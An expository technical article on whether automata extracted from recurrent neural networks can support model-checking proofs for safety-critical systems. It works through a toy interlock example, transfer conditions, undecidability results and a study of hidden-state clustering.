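# Can automata extracted from recurrent neural networks support verification in safety-critical systems?

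## Recurrent networks, automata and verification

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time. After each item it updates a vector called the hidden state, which is its only record of earlier items. Engineers use such networks for tasks like intrusion detection and forecasting, where the right output depends on what came earlier. A finite automaton also reads a sequence one item at a time, but it has only finitely many states, often few enough to draw on a page. Since the early 1990s researchers have built automata from trained recurrent networks, at first mainly to see what a network had learned. Some later work also aims at verification, or proving that a system meets a stated requirement.

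Proof is most valuable for systems whose failure would do serious harm. Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* calls a system safety-critical if its failure could kill people, destroy valuable property or harm the environment. Its examples include medical devices, aircraft flight control and nuclear systems. According to IEEE's *Safety Critical*, these systems have special requirements for how engineers develop and verify them, and for the evidence of reliability engineers need before deployment. A good score on a few thousand test sequences is weak evidence of reliability because it covers only those sequences.

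### The network as a pair of functions

A recurrent network is a pair of functions. The update h' = f(h, a) gives the next hidden state from the current hidden state *h* and input *a*, and g(h) gives the output. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023) treats every network it studies in this form. The functions f and g include the network's weights and internal wiring, and most extraction methods assume very little about them, as Jacobsson (2006) observes in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*.

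The common kinds of recurrent network differ in their update function f. An Elman network, the simplest, computes h' = tanh(Wh + Ua + b), where W and U are learned matrices, b is a learned vector and tanh maps each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a second vector, the memory cell, and uses gates, which are factors between 0 and 1, to set how much of the cell to keep and how much to overwrite. A gated recurrent unit network (GRU) also uses gates but has no separate cell. State-space models such as Mamba use an update that is linear in h, and in Mamba the coefficients depend on the current input.

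Gates make extraction harder in practice. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) chose Elman networks in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* partly for this reason, arguing that in gated networks the next hidden state no longer depends on the current one alone. This objection no longer applies if h is defined to include everything the network carries forward. Muškardin and colleagues do this for an LSTM by concatenating its hidden vector and memory cell.

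### The automaton, and an interlock as example

A deterministic finite automaton consists of a finite set of states Q, an initial state, a set of final states, and a transition function δ that takes a state and an input symbol to exactly one next state. The automaton accepts a sequence if it leads from the initial state to a final one. A Moore machine is the same except that every state has an output instead of being classed as final or non-final. It differs from the pair (f, g) only in that Q is finite. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) therefore describes a recurrent network as an infinite automaton.

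The running example is a small interlock that controls whether a machine may run. At each step it receives one of three inputs: *fault* (a sensor reports a problem), *clear* (an operator has dealt with it) or *tick* (time passes and nothing else happens). It has two states and starts in OK.

| State | on fault | on clear | on tick | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK | FAULT | OK | OK | go |
| FAULT | FAULT | OK | FAULT | stop |

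The interlock must never output "go" between a fault and the next clear. This is a safety property, meaning that a finite sequence is enough to show any violation.

An Elman network with a single hidden number, h, can do the same job. It updates h by h' = tanh(3h + b), where b is −6 on a fault, +6 on a clear and 0 on a tick, and outputs "go" whenever h is above 0. Starting from h = 1, a tick gives 0.9951, a fault gives −0.9952, another tick gives −0.9949 and a clear brings h back to 0.9952. The exact value depends on the whole history, so the network passes through many different hidden states. But all of them lie within 0.006 of either 1, which corresponds to OK, or −1, which corresponds to FAULT.

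### The basic extraction recipe

Extraction tries to find such groups in a network that nobody designed by hand. Omlin and Giles developed the classic procedure in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996) and in earlier work with others. It divides the range of each of the N hidden units into q equal intervals, which splits the space of hidden states into q^N cells. Starting from the cell that contains the initial hidden state, the procedure feeds the network every input symbol in turn and records which cell each new hidden state falls in. Each newly reached cell becomes a state of the automaton, and each symbol labels the transition it causes. The search proceeds breadth-first until no new cells appear. A standard algorithm then minimises the automaton by merging states that no future input could tell apart.

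On the one-number interlock with q = 2, the cells are "h below 0" and "h above 0", and the search ends after six transitions with exactly the table above. Larger networks are less obliging. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) points to the obvious drawback, that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. Fifty units cut in two give about 10^15 cells. The search visits only the cells it can reach, but that can still be far too many. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), the grid method ran under a time limit on GRU networks with 50 hidden units, trained on languages that a five-state automaton can define. With a three-letter alphabet it produced automata of roughly 4,500 states, and these covered under 3% of the test strings of length 50. (The alternative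 in that work's title learns an automaton from the network's answers to chosen queries.)

Later versions replace the fixed grid with clusters, groups of nearby hidden states that the data themselves suggest. The order of work changes a little:

1. Run the trained network on many sequences and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Cluster the recorded vectors and treat each cluster as one abstract state.
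3. Record which cluster follows which on each input symbol.
4. Minimise the resulting automaton.

In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) cluster the vectors with k-means, which fixes the number of clusters in advance and assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre. The approach is still in use. Ginn and colleagues apply it to word inflection and spelling in natural languages, aiming to replace the network with a finite-state device that needs less computation.

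*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that recording the transitions usually reveals a conflict, in which the same symbol leads from one cluster to two different ones. The network itself is deterministic, and Jacobsson explains that the conflict arises because clustering discards information. If two hidden states share a cluster and the network sends one to B and the other to C, the clusters alone are not enough to predict which comes next. Wang and colleagues keep the transitions they observe more often and drop the rest. Ginn and colleagues first try to split the cluster, then drop any conflicting transitions that fall below a threshold. Both approaches are sensible for obtaining a compact and mostly accurate rule, but they are worrying for verification because the rare transition may be the dangerous one.

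### Why verifiers want an automaton

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a finite state machine meets a specification, where a specification is a precise statement of the behaviour required. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, describe three components: a language for specifications, a way to encode the system as a state machine, and an exhaustive search of the state space. The language is usually a temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The interlock's requirement comes out as

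G(fault → (¬go W clear)),

where G means "at every step" and "p W q" means that p holds until q occurs, or forever if q never does.

The check is short enough to do by hand. It adds to the interlock one bit of memory that is on while a fault is pending, meaning that no clear has followed it yet. There are four combinations of state and bit, and the forbidden one is OK with a fault pending, since the interlock outputs "go" in OK. From the start (OK, nothing pending), a fault leads to FAULT with a fault pending, while clear and tick change nothing. From FAULT with a fault pending, a clear leads back to the start and the other two inputs change nothing. These six transitions reach only two combinations, neither of which is forbidden, so no input sequence of any length can reach the forbidden one.

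Testing cannot match this, because running all of the roughly 3.5 billion input sequences of length 20 would still establish nothing for certain about length 21. A failed check is also useful because it produces a counterexample. If the automaton had contained a transition from FAULT to OK on a tick, the search would have returned the sequence "fault, tick". Clarke and colleagues consider counterexamples invaluable for debugging and say that some people use model checking only for this purpose.

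Clarke and colleagues give a running time for checking formulas like the one above that is linear in the size of the state graph and exponential in the length of the formula. The exponential growth is tolerable because formulas tend to be short. Basic algorithms that list every state explicitly may be adequate for about a million states. More refined ones can handle many more, but the explosion in the number of states remains the field's main difficulty.

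Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network of a simple type, whether the network accepts at least one input string. These are Elman networks whose hidden units use the function max(0, x) and whose output unit uses a sigmoid. Such a network can simulate any probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves between its states at random, by storing the probability of each state in its hidden vector. The corresponding question for probabilistic automata was already known to be undecidable. For Büchi automata, which are finite automata that read infinite sequences, the question can be answered in time proportional to the number of states and transitions.

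The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. On a real computer, the hidden state has finite precision, so the network is strictly a finite machine, but this helps verification very little because fifty 32-bit numbers allow 2^1600 combinations. Verification therefore needs an abstraction. In *Model Checking*, Clarke defines the method's scope as systems that are finite-state or have finite-state abstractions, and an extracted automaton is a candidate for such an abstraction.

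### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The claim that somebody has "verified a network through its automaton" runs together three separate questions.

*Does the automaton match the network?* The usual measure is fidelity, the share of test sequences on which the two give the same answer.

The usual measure of how well the network matches the task is accuracy, the share of test sequences on which the network gives the right answer. Wang and colleagues define accuracy and one other measure, and report the two separately.

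A model checker decides whether the automaton satisfies the specification. Of the three questions, this is the only one ordinarily answered by a proof; fidelity and accuracy are estimated from a sample.

The answers can differ. For example, an interlock that always outputs "stop" satisfies the safety property but is useless at its task. Many tasks also have no full specification to check. Bollig gives the example of an image classifier. Anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need the network. Usually one can specify only a narrower property, such as that small changes to an image do not entirely change its classification.

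The most dangerous combination is a correct automaton extracted from a faulty network. The one-number network becomes an example if its update is changed to h' = tanh(0.9h + b), with b = 0.05 on a tick and the other two values of b as before. A fault now sets h to about −1, but h drifts upwards with each tick: −0.69, −0.52, −0.39, −0.29, −0.21, −0.14, −0.08, −0.02 and, on the ninth tick, +0.03. The network then outputs "go" with a fault still pending. Yet it handles all 29,523 input sequences of one to nine symbols correctly. An analyst who recorded hidden states on exactly those sequences, and grouped them by whether h is above or below 0, would obtain the two-state interlock without conflict. Accuracy and fidelity on the sample would both be 100%, and the model checker would prove the property, but the network would still violate it on a fault followed by nine ticks. Whether a proof carries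 over depends on how the abstraction relates the automaton to the network on all inputs, which an agreement score on a sample cannot establish.

The example is contrived, and a finer clustering might have exposed the drift, but trained networks do make mistakes on long inputs. Muškardin and colleagues cite an evaluation by Wang and others in which the extracted rules classified longer sequences more precisely than the networks they came from. This helps anyone trying to recover the rule behind the data, but it is a problem for verification because the automaton and the network disagree on some inputs.

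## When a proof about the automaton holds for the network

The drifting network and the two-state interlock agree on every sequence of up to nine symbols but disagree on a sequence of ten symbols. For a proof about an automaton to hold for a network, a relation between the two must hold for sequences of every length. A condition on single steps is enough to guarantee this.

### The transfer condition

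Let α be the state abstraction, the function that assigns each hidden state to an abstract state. Write h₀ for the network's initial hidden state, q₀ for the automaton's initial state and λ(q) for the automaton's output in state q. A hidden state is reachable if some input sequence leads to it from h₀. The transfer condition has three parts:

- Start: α(h₀) = q₀.
- Step: α(f(h, a)) = δ(α(h), a) for every reachable h and every input a.
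- Output: g(h) = λ(α(h)) for every reachable h.

The step part requires that running the network on one input and then looking up the abstract state gives the same abstract state as looking it up first and then running the automaton on that input. The output part requires all reachable hidden states within one abstract state to give the same output.

Induction on sequence length then shows that the network and the automaton behave the same on every sequence. By the start part, α maps the network's initial state to the automaton's, which covers the empty sequence. Now suppose that some sequence w takes the network to h and the automaton to q, with α(h) = q. One more input a moves the network to f(h, a) and the automaton to δ(q, a), and the step part gives α(f(h, a)) = δ(α(h), a) = δ(q, a). So the two correspond after every sequence, and by the output part their outputs agree at each step.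 Anything a model checker proves about the automaton's outputs is therefore also true of the network's.

The sound interlock network from the previous section, h' = tanh(3h + b), meets the condition if α assigns positive h to OK and negative h to FAULT. Its hidden state stays between −1 and 1, so 3h − 6 is always negative and 3h + 6 is always positive. A fault therefore always makes h negative, and a clear always makes it positive. On a tick, h keeps its sign because tanh(3h) has the same sign as h. This argument covers every hidden state except 0, which the network never reaches, so it proves the network safe for all time without any test data. The drifting network violates the step part of the condition when h has risen to −0.02, because the next tick takes it to +0.03.

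*Recurrent Neural Networks and Finite Automata* (Siegelmann, 1996) defines simulation using two maps, one that encodes automaton states as network states and one that decodes them back. Running the network from an encoded state and then decoding must give the state that the automaton would have reached. Here α is the decoding map. Siegelmann uses the definition to build networks, and proves that 3sm units are enough to simulate any automaton with s states and m input symbols. The units may use any activation function that levels off at one value for large positive inputs and a different value for large negative inputs, as tanh does. The correspondence holds by construction in such a network, whereas extraction has to find α and δ for a network that is already trained.

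Matching behaviour also comes close to implying the condition. Suppose a network and an automaton give the same outputs on all sequences, and the automaton has no unreachable states and no two states with the same future behaviour. Define α(h) as the state that the automaton reaches on any sequence that takes the network to h. The choice of sequence makes no difference, because sequences that lead to the same h have the same future behaviour, and only one state of the automaton has that behaviour. *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (2023) proves a general version of this result for dynamical systems with finite or discrete outputs. So some α always meets the condition for such an automaton, though a clustering algorithm may find a different one.

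### A weaker condition that is enough for safety

Safety properties can be verified without exact agreement between the automaton and the network. The automaton can have several transitions on the same symbol, so that δ(q, a) is a set of possible next states and λ(q) a set of possible outputs. The weaker condition keeps the requirement on the start state and otherwise requires only that α(f(h, a)) belong to δ(α(h), a) and that g(h) belong to λ(α(h)), for every reachable h and every a. The same induction shows that each run of the network corresponds to some run of the automaton. The automaton may also have runs that correspond to no run of the network, which makes it an over-approximation.

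A safety property proved for the automaton also holds for the network if, for every input sequence, the automaton has a run with the same outputs as the network. Any violation by the network would then also appear in a run of the automaton, and the model checker's exhaustive search would have found it.

Claims that something good *can* happen do not carry over from the automaton to the network. For example, a broken interlock network might output "stop" forever, so that all its hidden states belong to FAULT. The interlock automaton over-approximates this network if it is changed to start in FAULT and to let a clear lead from there either to OK or back to FAULT. The changed automaton satisfies the safety property, and in some of its runs the machine restarts after a clear, which never happens in the network.

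If a model checker proves that something good *will* happen on every run of the over-approximation, the same holds for the network, because the automaton's runs include all of the network's. But the extra transitions tend to make such proofs impossible. The automaton just described can stay in FAULT through any number of clears, so it fails the check "a clear always restarts the machine" even if the network itself would pass. This limitation matters where stopping is itself dangerous, as it is for a ventilator.

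Over-approximation also produces false alarms, called spurious counterexamples, which are violations that occur in the abstraction but not in the network. Suppose an analyst divides the hidden states of the sound network at 0.2 instead of 0. The lower group then contains 0.1, where the network would output "go". If the analyst does not know which hidden states are reachable, the automaton must permit "go" in the state that a fault leads to. The model checker then returns "fault" as a counterexample, although on that input the network's hidden state goes to −0.995 and the network outputs "stop".

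False alarms are easy to recognise. The network is deterministic, so running it once on the input sequence that triggered the alarm shows whether the violation is real. A successful proof provides no such sequence to check, so a mistake in the abstraction can go unnoticed. This is a particular problem for automata built from recorded runs. They contain only the observed transitions, minus any that the extraction method dropped as too rare, so they are not guaranteed to meet even the weaker condition.

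### The argument in five premises

In full, the argument for verifying a network through its automaton runs as follows.

1. The hidden states that the network can reach fall into finitely many clusters.
2. Each cluster matches one automaton state: its hidden states give the same output, and no later input tells them apart.
3. The automaton contains every transition that the network can make between clusters.
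4. The specification expresses the real requirement, and the model checker has checked it correctly.
5. The deployed system is the one that the analyst examined.

Therefore the deployed system meets the requirement.

A safety proof depends on some of the premises more than others. Clustering (premise 1) is largely a convenience. The transfer condition requires finitely many groups but not gaps between them. Gaps make the groups much easier to find, but whether trained networks have them is an empirical question. A failure of matching (premise 2) need not harm a safety proof. If a cluster mixes hidden states but the automaton includes all the resulting transitions and outputs, the analyst only gets false alarms. Missing transitions (premise 3) are more dangerous, because a path to a violation may run through one of them. Premise 4 is a routine part of verification, and model checkers handle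 their half of it well.

A small change of arithmetic can break premise 5. Suppose that an interlock network stores a fault by setting its hidden state h to 1 and multiplying it by exactly 1 on every tick, and outputs "go" whenever h is below 0.5. Engineers then convert the multiplier to a signed 8-bit fixed-point format with seven fractional bits. The largest number in that format is 127/128, or about 0.992, so h now shrinks slightly on every tick. On the 89th tick after a fault, h drops below 0.5 and the machine starts up.

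### A leaking interlock

The same defect can be present from the beginning, even when extraction appears to work perfectly. For example, suppose a network has one hidden number, h, which starts at 0. A fault sets h to 1, a clear sets it to 0, and a tick multiplies it by 0.99. The output is "go" when h is below 0.5 and "stop" otherwise. The update is linear in h with a coefficient that depends on the input, much as in Mamba. An LSTM whose gate keeps 99% of the memory cell on each tick would behave similarly.

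An analyst runs the network on all 21,523,359 sequences of one to 15 symbols. Every hidden state reached is either 0 or a power of 0.99 between 0.869 (fourteen ticks after a fault) and 1. The gap between the two groups is more than six times as wide as the upper group, so any reasonable clustering method will separate them. The recorded transitions contain no conflict, the extracted automaton is the two-state interlock, and its fidelity on these sequences is 100%. The model checker proves the safety property for the automaton.

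After a fault, h falls to 0.505 over 68 ticks and to 0.4998 on the 69th, and the network outputs "go" with the fault still pending. If a tick lasts one second, the machine restarts itself a little over a minute after the sensor reported a problem.

Premise 3 fails here. The upper cluster looks self-contained because the recordings stop at 0.869, so they don't show what a tick does from there. In longer runs, the hidden state would have kept falling, past 0.5 and towards 0. With two cells, the classic grid procedure returns the same two-state interlock after six transitions, because it tries each input only from the first hidden state it meets in a cell, which is 1 in the upper cell.

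This network has an exact automaton with 70 states. One is OK, and the others are the 69 hidden-state values 1, 0.99, 0.99², …, 0.99⁶⁸, at which the output is still "stop". From 0.99⁶⁹ onwards, the hidden state behaves just as 0 does. The automaton is effectively a countdown, and a model checker would find the violation in it at once.

Other authors have deliberately built networks with similar delays. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) gives a three-unit example that predicts the same symbol with near certainty 100 times and from then on predicts the end of the string. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies controllers that read and write digits on an unbounded grid and learn arithmetic from step-by-step records of the schoolbook methods. It constructs a 14-state controller for binary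 addition that reproduces every correct record for operands of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. A correct controller needs only 11 states. For binary multiplication, the faulty controller reproduces the correct records for operands of up to five digits and has 38 states, while the correct one has 32.

Training did not usually produce such failures in their experiments. Among the networks with enough room for a faulty controller, five of six configurations for each task passed every test, with operands of up to 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication. Some trained networks added two 5,000-digit numbers made up of nines, which takes 50,070,010 steps, without one wrong action. This is good evidence that gradient descent can find rules that stay correct over very long runs. Such a test would expose a leak of one part in a hundred but could miss a leak of one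 part in a billion.

Papazov and colleagues also come closest to carrying out the whole five-premise argument. They extract finite controllers from their trained networks and prove eight of them correct for inputs of every length, covering binary and decimal arithmetic and the simulation of arbitrary Turing machines. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the authors verified them. The proofs apply to the extracted controllers, and extending them to the networks requires a further assumption for each of the two extraction methods.

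One method links recorded hidden states that lie within a distance ε of each other and treats each connected group as a state. If the groups' transitions conflict, it halves ε and starts again. The method assumes that no further run of the network would change the resulting graph. In the example plotted in the paper, the graph stopped changing after 23 sampled runs. On the 15-symbol recordings of the leaking interlock, the same method would return the two-state automaton with, for example, an ε of 0.05.

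The other method uses networks whose hidden state is a list of probabilities, ideally with all the weight on a single state. Let ε now stand for the furthest the hidden state ever strays from this ideal, μ for the smallest lead of the right action over its closest rival, and ρ for the largest rounding error in a score. If μ > ε + 2ρ, the network always picks the right action. Establishing ε is hard because it must hold for runs of every length. In the leaking interlock, the deviation starts at zero and grows with each tick until it passes 0.5. In the trained networks, the unwanted probabilities fell to around 10⁻⁷, and further with more training, but never reached zero. Whether they accumulate or die out over a run depends on the rest of the network. Experiments support both assumptions, but the paper does not prove them.

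### Why no general test exists

For some common types of network, no program can correctly decide, for every network of that type and every automaton, whether the transfer condition holds.

The proofs use a network as a general-purpose computer. The standard mathematical model of such a computer is a Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape of symbols. The digits of a single hidden unit's value can encode the whole tape. Siegelmann summarises earlier work with Sontag showing that networks with piecewise-linear units have the power of a finite automaton if their weights are integers, and of a Turing machine if their weights are rational. No algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine ever halts, so some questions about networks that can simulate one are also undecidable.

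Chen and colleagues consider networks with rational weights, one layer of ReLU units (which compute max(0, x)), and an output that gives a probability for each possible next symbol. They prove that no algorithm can decide whether two such networks assign the same probability to every string. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove the same for a network and an automaton, even when the automaton has only one state. At every step, their automaton gives probability 1/2 to one more symbol and 1/2 to the end of the string. Their network simulates a Turing machine in its hidden state and gives the same probabilities, changing them only if the machine halts. With one abstract state there is only one possible α, so the transfer condition is that the network gives these equal probabilities in every reachable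 hidden state, which is true exactly when the machine never halts.

No algorithm can compute the distance between such a network and an automaton, whatever the distance measure, because checking whether the distance is zero would decide whether they are equivalent. Any error score over all sequences is therefore an estimate, unless the network has a special property that makes the exact score computable. Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that no algorithm can decide whether a network gives at least a certain probability to some string that a given finite automaton accepts. Deciding this would be a safety check if the automaton accepted the forbidden sequences. The result is consistent with Bollig's theorem in the previous section, that no algorithm can decide in general whether a network accepts any string at all.

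These theorems concern whole classes of networks, so individual cases can still be easy, as tanh(3h + b) was with a few lines of algebra. The theorems also depend on the type of unit. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether equivalence stays undecidable with sigmoid or tanh units. If the hidden units are threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, the network has finitely many hidden states, so the acceptance question becomes decidable, a result Bollig sets as an exercise.

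One alternative is to check for approximate agreement. A network or probabilistic automaton is consistent if the probabilities it assigns to all finite strings add up to 1. Marzouk and de la Higuera give an algorithm that, when both are consistent, decides whether they assign any string probabilities that differ by more than c. It goes through strings until those checked account for at least 1 − c of the total probability under each machine. Every remaining string then has probability at most c under both, so the two values can't differ by more than c.

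Chen and colleagues prove that consistency is itself undecidable, and their results imply that no computable function of the network's size limits how long the search may take. The measure is also poorly suited to safety. If a network spreads its probability evenly over all sequences of 20 symbols, where each symbol is one of three inputs, each sequence has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A disastrous error on one of them would go undetected unless c were smaller than that.

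### Limits on length and precision

Many systems run for a limited time between resets, and a limit on length does make the problem decidable. It remains hard. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, take a ReLU network that is only four units wide and apply it repeatedly to its own output. They ask whether any starting point in a given region can reach a target region within T steps. The answer depends on how one writes T:

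- With T in unary, as a row of T tally marks, the problem is NP-complete. A solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.
- With T in binary, where 20 digits are enough for a million steps, it is NEXP-complete, and no polynomial-time algorithm exists.
- With no limit on T, it is undecidable.

A narrow network is therefore no easier in the worst case, though each step may pass through many layers. The difficulty comes from the number of steps. For tanh and other smooth units, Bournez and colleagues show that a version of the unary problem with a margin for error is NP-complete at a width of six. Their ReLU construction relies on magnifying a coordinate fourfold each time the tape moves. They leave open the case of networks that never magnify differences, which they expect to be easier.

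Comparing a network with an automaton up to a length limit is also hard. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that exact comparison is EXP-hard, which again rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. Approximate comparison is NP-hard even for consistent networks, and they argue that this extends to LSTMs, GRUs, and networks that store each number in two bits.

The finite precision of a real computer removes the undecidability in principle. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, so it can hold only about twelve of the base-4 digits these constructions use to store their tape. But 64 units of 32 bits each allow up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ states, or about 10⁶¹⁶. Papazov and colleagues say they extract smaller automata because such automata are prohibitively large.

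A network may use only a tiny part of that space, but it can also need much of it. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023) notes that D threshold units can take 2^D different values. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives an example with two units, each of which switches on when its own symbol first appears and then stays on. All four combinations are useful states. By the same reasoning, the minimal automaton for a 64-unit network that records which of 64 machines have reported a fault has 2⁶⁴ states, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

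The number of states also determines how much testing would amount to a proof. By a standard result of automata theory, if a network is equivalent to some automaton with at most N states, and the extracted automaton has n, then agreement on every sequence of up to N + n − 2 symbols implies agreement on all sequences. For the leaking interlock, N is 70 and n is 2, which gives a length of 70. This is also the length of the shortest sequence on which the interlock fails (one fault and 69 ticks). With N = 2²⁰⁴⁸, the result is useless in practice. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute a sufficient test length for controllers that can also write to an unbounded memory.

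Much of the difficulty with the transfer condition comes from its restriction to reachable h. An analyst can drop that restriction and require the step and output parts to hold for every h in the region that α assigns to an abstract state, whether or not the network ever reaches it. This condition is stronger, but checking it takes only a finite number of questions about single steps, one for each abstract state and input, plus one about outputs for each abstract state. If the network uses ReLU units and the regions have flat sides, all of these questions are decidable. Bollig shows that problems of this type are coNP-complete, so a failure is quick to confirm once found. For tanh and sigmoid units the general theory is less settled, since Bollig relates it to an open question of Tarski's about the exponential function.

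The proof for tanh(3h + b) used this stronger check, since it covered every h between −1 and 1 except 0. The leaking interlock fails the check, as it should, because the region from 0.5 to 1 contains 0.502, and a tick takes 0.502 to 0.497. A sound network can also fail because of hidden states it never reaches, so the result depends heavily on how the analyst draws the regions.

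## Whether hidden states form clusters that match automaton states

Extraction by clustering assumes that a trained network keeps its hidden states in compact groups, each belonging to a single automaton state, which would make the regions easy to draw. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2024) calls this assumption the clustering hypothesis. It combines premise 1 of the argument, that the groups exist, with premise 2, that they match automaton states. The two premises need separate evidence because a network can have sharp clusters that have little to do with its task.

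### Where clusters come from

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, gives a theoretical reason to expect clusters that match automaton states. A network that performs a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to mimic the minimal automaton for that computation. An online textbook page, *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, explains that this result applies to robust computation, which stays correct when small errors disturb the hidden state. Such a network has a separate region of hidden states for each automaton state, and each region is thick enough that a small error does not move the hidden state out of it.

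The sound interlock network, h' = tanh(3h + b), has regions of this kind. Suppose an error of up to 0.43 in either direction disturbs h at every step. If h is at least 0.39, a tick takes it to at least 0.82, and the error cannot bring it back below 0.39. By symmetry, an h of −0.39 or less stays at or below −0.39 on a tick. Faults and clears still send h to the correct side, so h never ends up in the wrong state's region.

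Casey's regions are a reasonable expectation under rounding errors, which are bounded, but not under every kind of physical noise. Gaussian noise, for example, has no upper limit, so during a long enough run of ticks some error would flip the interlock from FAULT to OK. In *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions*, Maass and Sontag prove that there are many regular languages (each the set of strings accepted by some finite automaton) that no recurrent network can recognise under such noise. Casey (1998) corrected the proof of a corollary stating that networks with noisy hidden states can perform only finite-state computations.

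A more basic limitation for a verifier is that the theorem assumes the network already computes the automaton robustly, which is what the verifier needs to check. The regions also need not look like clusters. Each contains all the hidden states with a given future behaviour, so it may be long and thin or come in several pieces, whereas a clustering algorithm detects only where the recorded vectors are dense.

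Clusters can also arise without training. Kolen (1994) showed this in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* with the Reber grammar, a small automaton. Other researchers had trained networks to predict the next letter in Reber strings and had attributed the clusters they found to the training. Kolen gave a two-unit network random weights and ran it, untrained, on Reber strings of up to eight letters. Its hidden states still clustered by the last two letters read. In the Reber grammar, the last two letters happen to determine the automaton state, so the clusters also matched the automaton states.

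This happens because each update shrinks the space of hidden states, an effect called contraction. For example, an interlock network might use the update h' = h/2 + b, where b is −0.5 on a fault, 0.5 on a clear and 0 on a tick. Any two hidden states that receive the same input end up half as far apart as before. After ten shared inputs they are within 0.002 of each other, regardless of earlier inputs. Clusters in such a network therefore reflect recent inputs, which is enough for the Reber grammar but not for the interlock. After a fault and ten ticks, h lies between −0.001 and 0. After a clear and ten ticks, it lies between 0 and 0.001. A clustering algorithm would put both states in one cluster around 0, although the correct output is "stop" after the fault and "go" after the clear.

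Clusters in a network's hidden states are weak evidence that it has learned an automaton. A proper test compares the clusters with the true automaton's states, which is possible only when that automaton is known.

### The ambiguity score

Muškardin and colleagues make this comparison by running the network and the ground-truth automaton side by side on the same words. Each recorded hidden state thus gets a label, the automaton state reached at the same moment. They then score each cluster by how far it mixes labels. If cluster k contains n_k vectors, of which n_{q,k} carry the label q, its ambiguity is

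amb(k) = −Σ_q (n_{q,k}/n_k) · log_{|Q|}(n_{q,k}/n_k),

where |Q| is the number of states in the ground-truth automaton and labels absent from the cluster contribute nothing. This is the entropy of the labels, scaled to run from 0 (all vectors have one label) to 1 (an even mixture of all the states).

Suppose the automaton has four states, and a cluster contains 95 vectors of one state and 5 of another. Its ambiguity is

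−(0.95 · log₄ 0.95 + 0.05 · log₄ 0.05) = 0.035 + 0.108 = 0.143.

Most of the score comes from the five stray vectors. An even split between two of the four states would score 0.5. Because the base of the logarithm is the number of automaton states, scores from different languages are only roughly comparable. The same 95-to-5 cluster would score 0.080 if the automaton had twelve states.

The ambiguity of a whole clustering is the average ambiguity of its clusters, weighted by cluster size. In an unweighted average, many tiny pure clusters can hide a few large mixed ones. In one configuration of the study, the unweighted average was 0.002 and the weighted average was 0.179. A clustering is perfect if its weighted ambiguity is zero, which means that each cluster contains only one automaton state, though several clusters may share the same state.

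### Results from 1,950 networks

Muškardin and colleagues trained networks on 59 regular languages. Five come from earlier work, including a model of a server for MQTT, a messaging protocol for connected devices. The other 54 come from 30 randomly generated finite automata with five or ten states and 24 randomly generated Moore machines with eight or twelve. For each language, they trained LSTMs, GRUs and Elman networks with either tanh or ReLU units. They used three network sizes and trained each configuration twice, which gave 1,416 networks. They kept the 1,350 with an accuracy of at least 80%. The training data for each language consisted of 50,000 random words of one to 15 symbols. Another 2,000 words produced about 10,000 distinct hidden states for clustering.

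A further 600 networks learned 15 context-free languages, such as correctly nested brackets. No finite automaton can fully recognise such a language, because nesting can go arbitrarily deep. The ground truth is instead a pushdown automaton, which has finitely many control states, called locations, and an unlimited stack for storing symbols. The study examined whether clusters matched the location alone, the location and stack height, or the location and top stack symbol.

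The study tested four clustering algorithms. For k-means, it set the number of clusters to various multiples of n, the number of states in the minimal ground-truth automaton. DBSCAN joins vectors that have enough neighbours within a chosen radius, and OPTICS works similarly but depends less on the radius. Mean shift finds peaks in the density of the vectors, and finds more of them with a smaller bandwidth. For comparison, the study trained two linear classifiers, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, on the true labels. These show whether flat boundaries can separate the states, but in practice an analyst would have no labels to train them on.

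| Method | Mean number of clusters, regular | Perfect, regular (of 1,350) | Perfect, context-free, location only (of 600) | Perfect, context-free, location and stack height (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (given true labels) | 8 | 1,235 | 43 | 30 |
| Linear discriminant analysis (given true labels) | 8 | 1,003 | 18 | 16 |
| k-means, n clusters | 8.5 | 49 | 0 | 4 |
| k-means, 6n clusters | 50 | 629 | 8 | 15 |
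| k-means, 8n clusters | 67 | 783 | 10 | 16 |
| DBSCAN, radius 1.5 | 99 | 639 | 12 | 9 |
| OPTICS | 156 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean shift, 1/4 of estimated bandwidth | 136 | 1,296 | 78 | 31 |
| Mean shift, 1/8 of estimated bandwidth | 391 | 1,331 | 260 | 81 |

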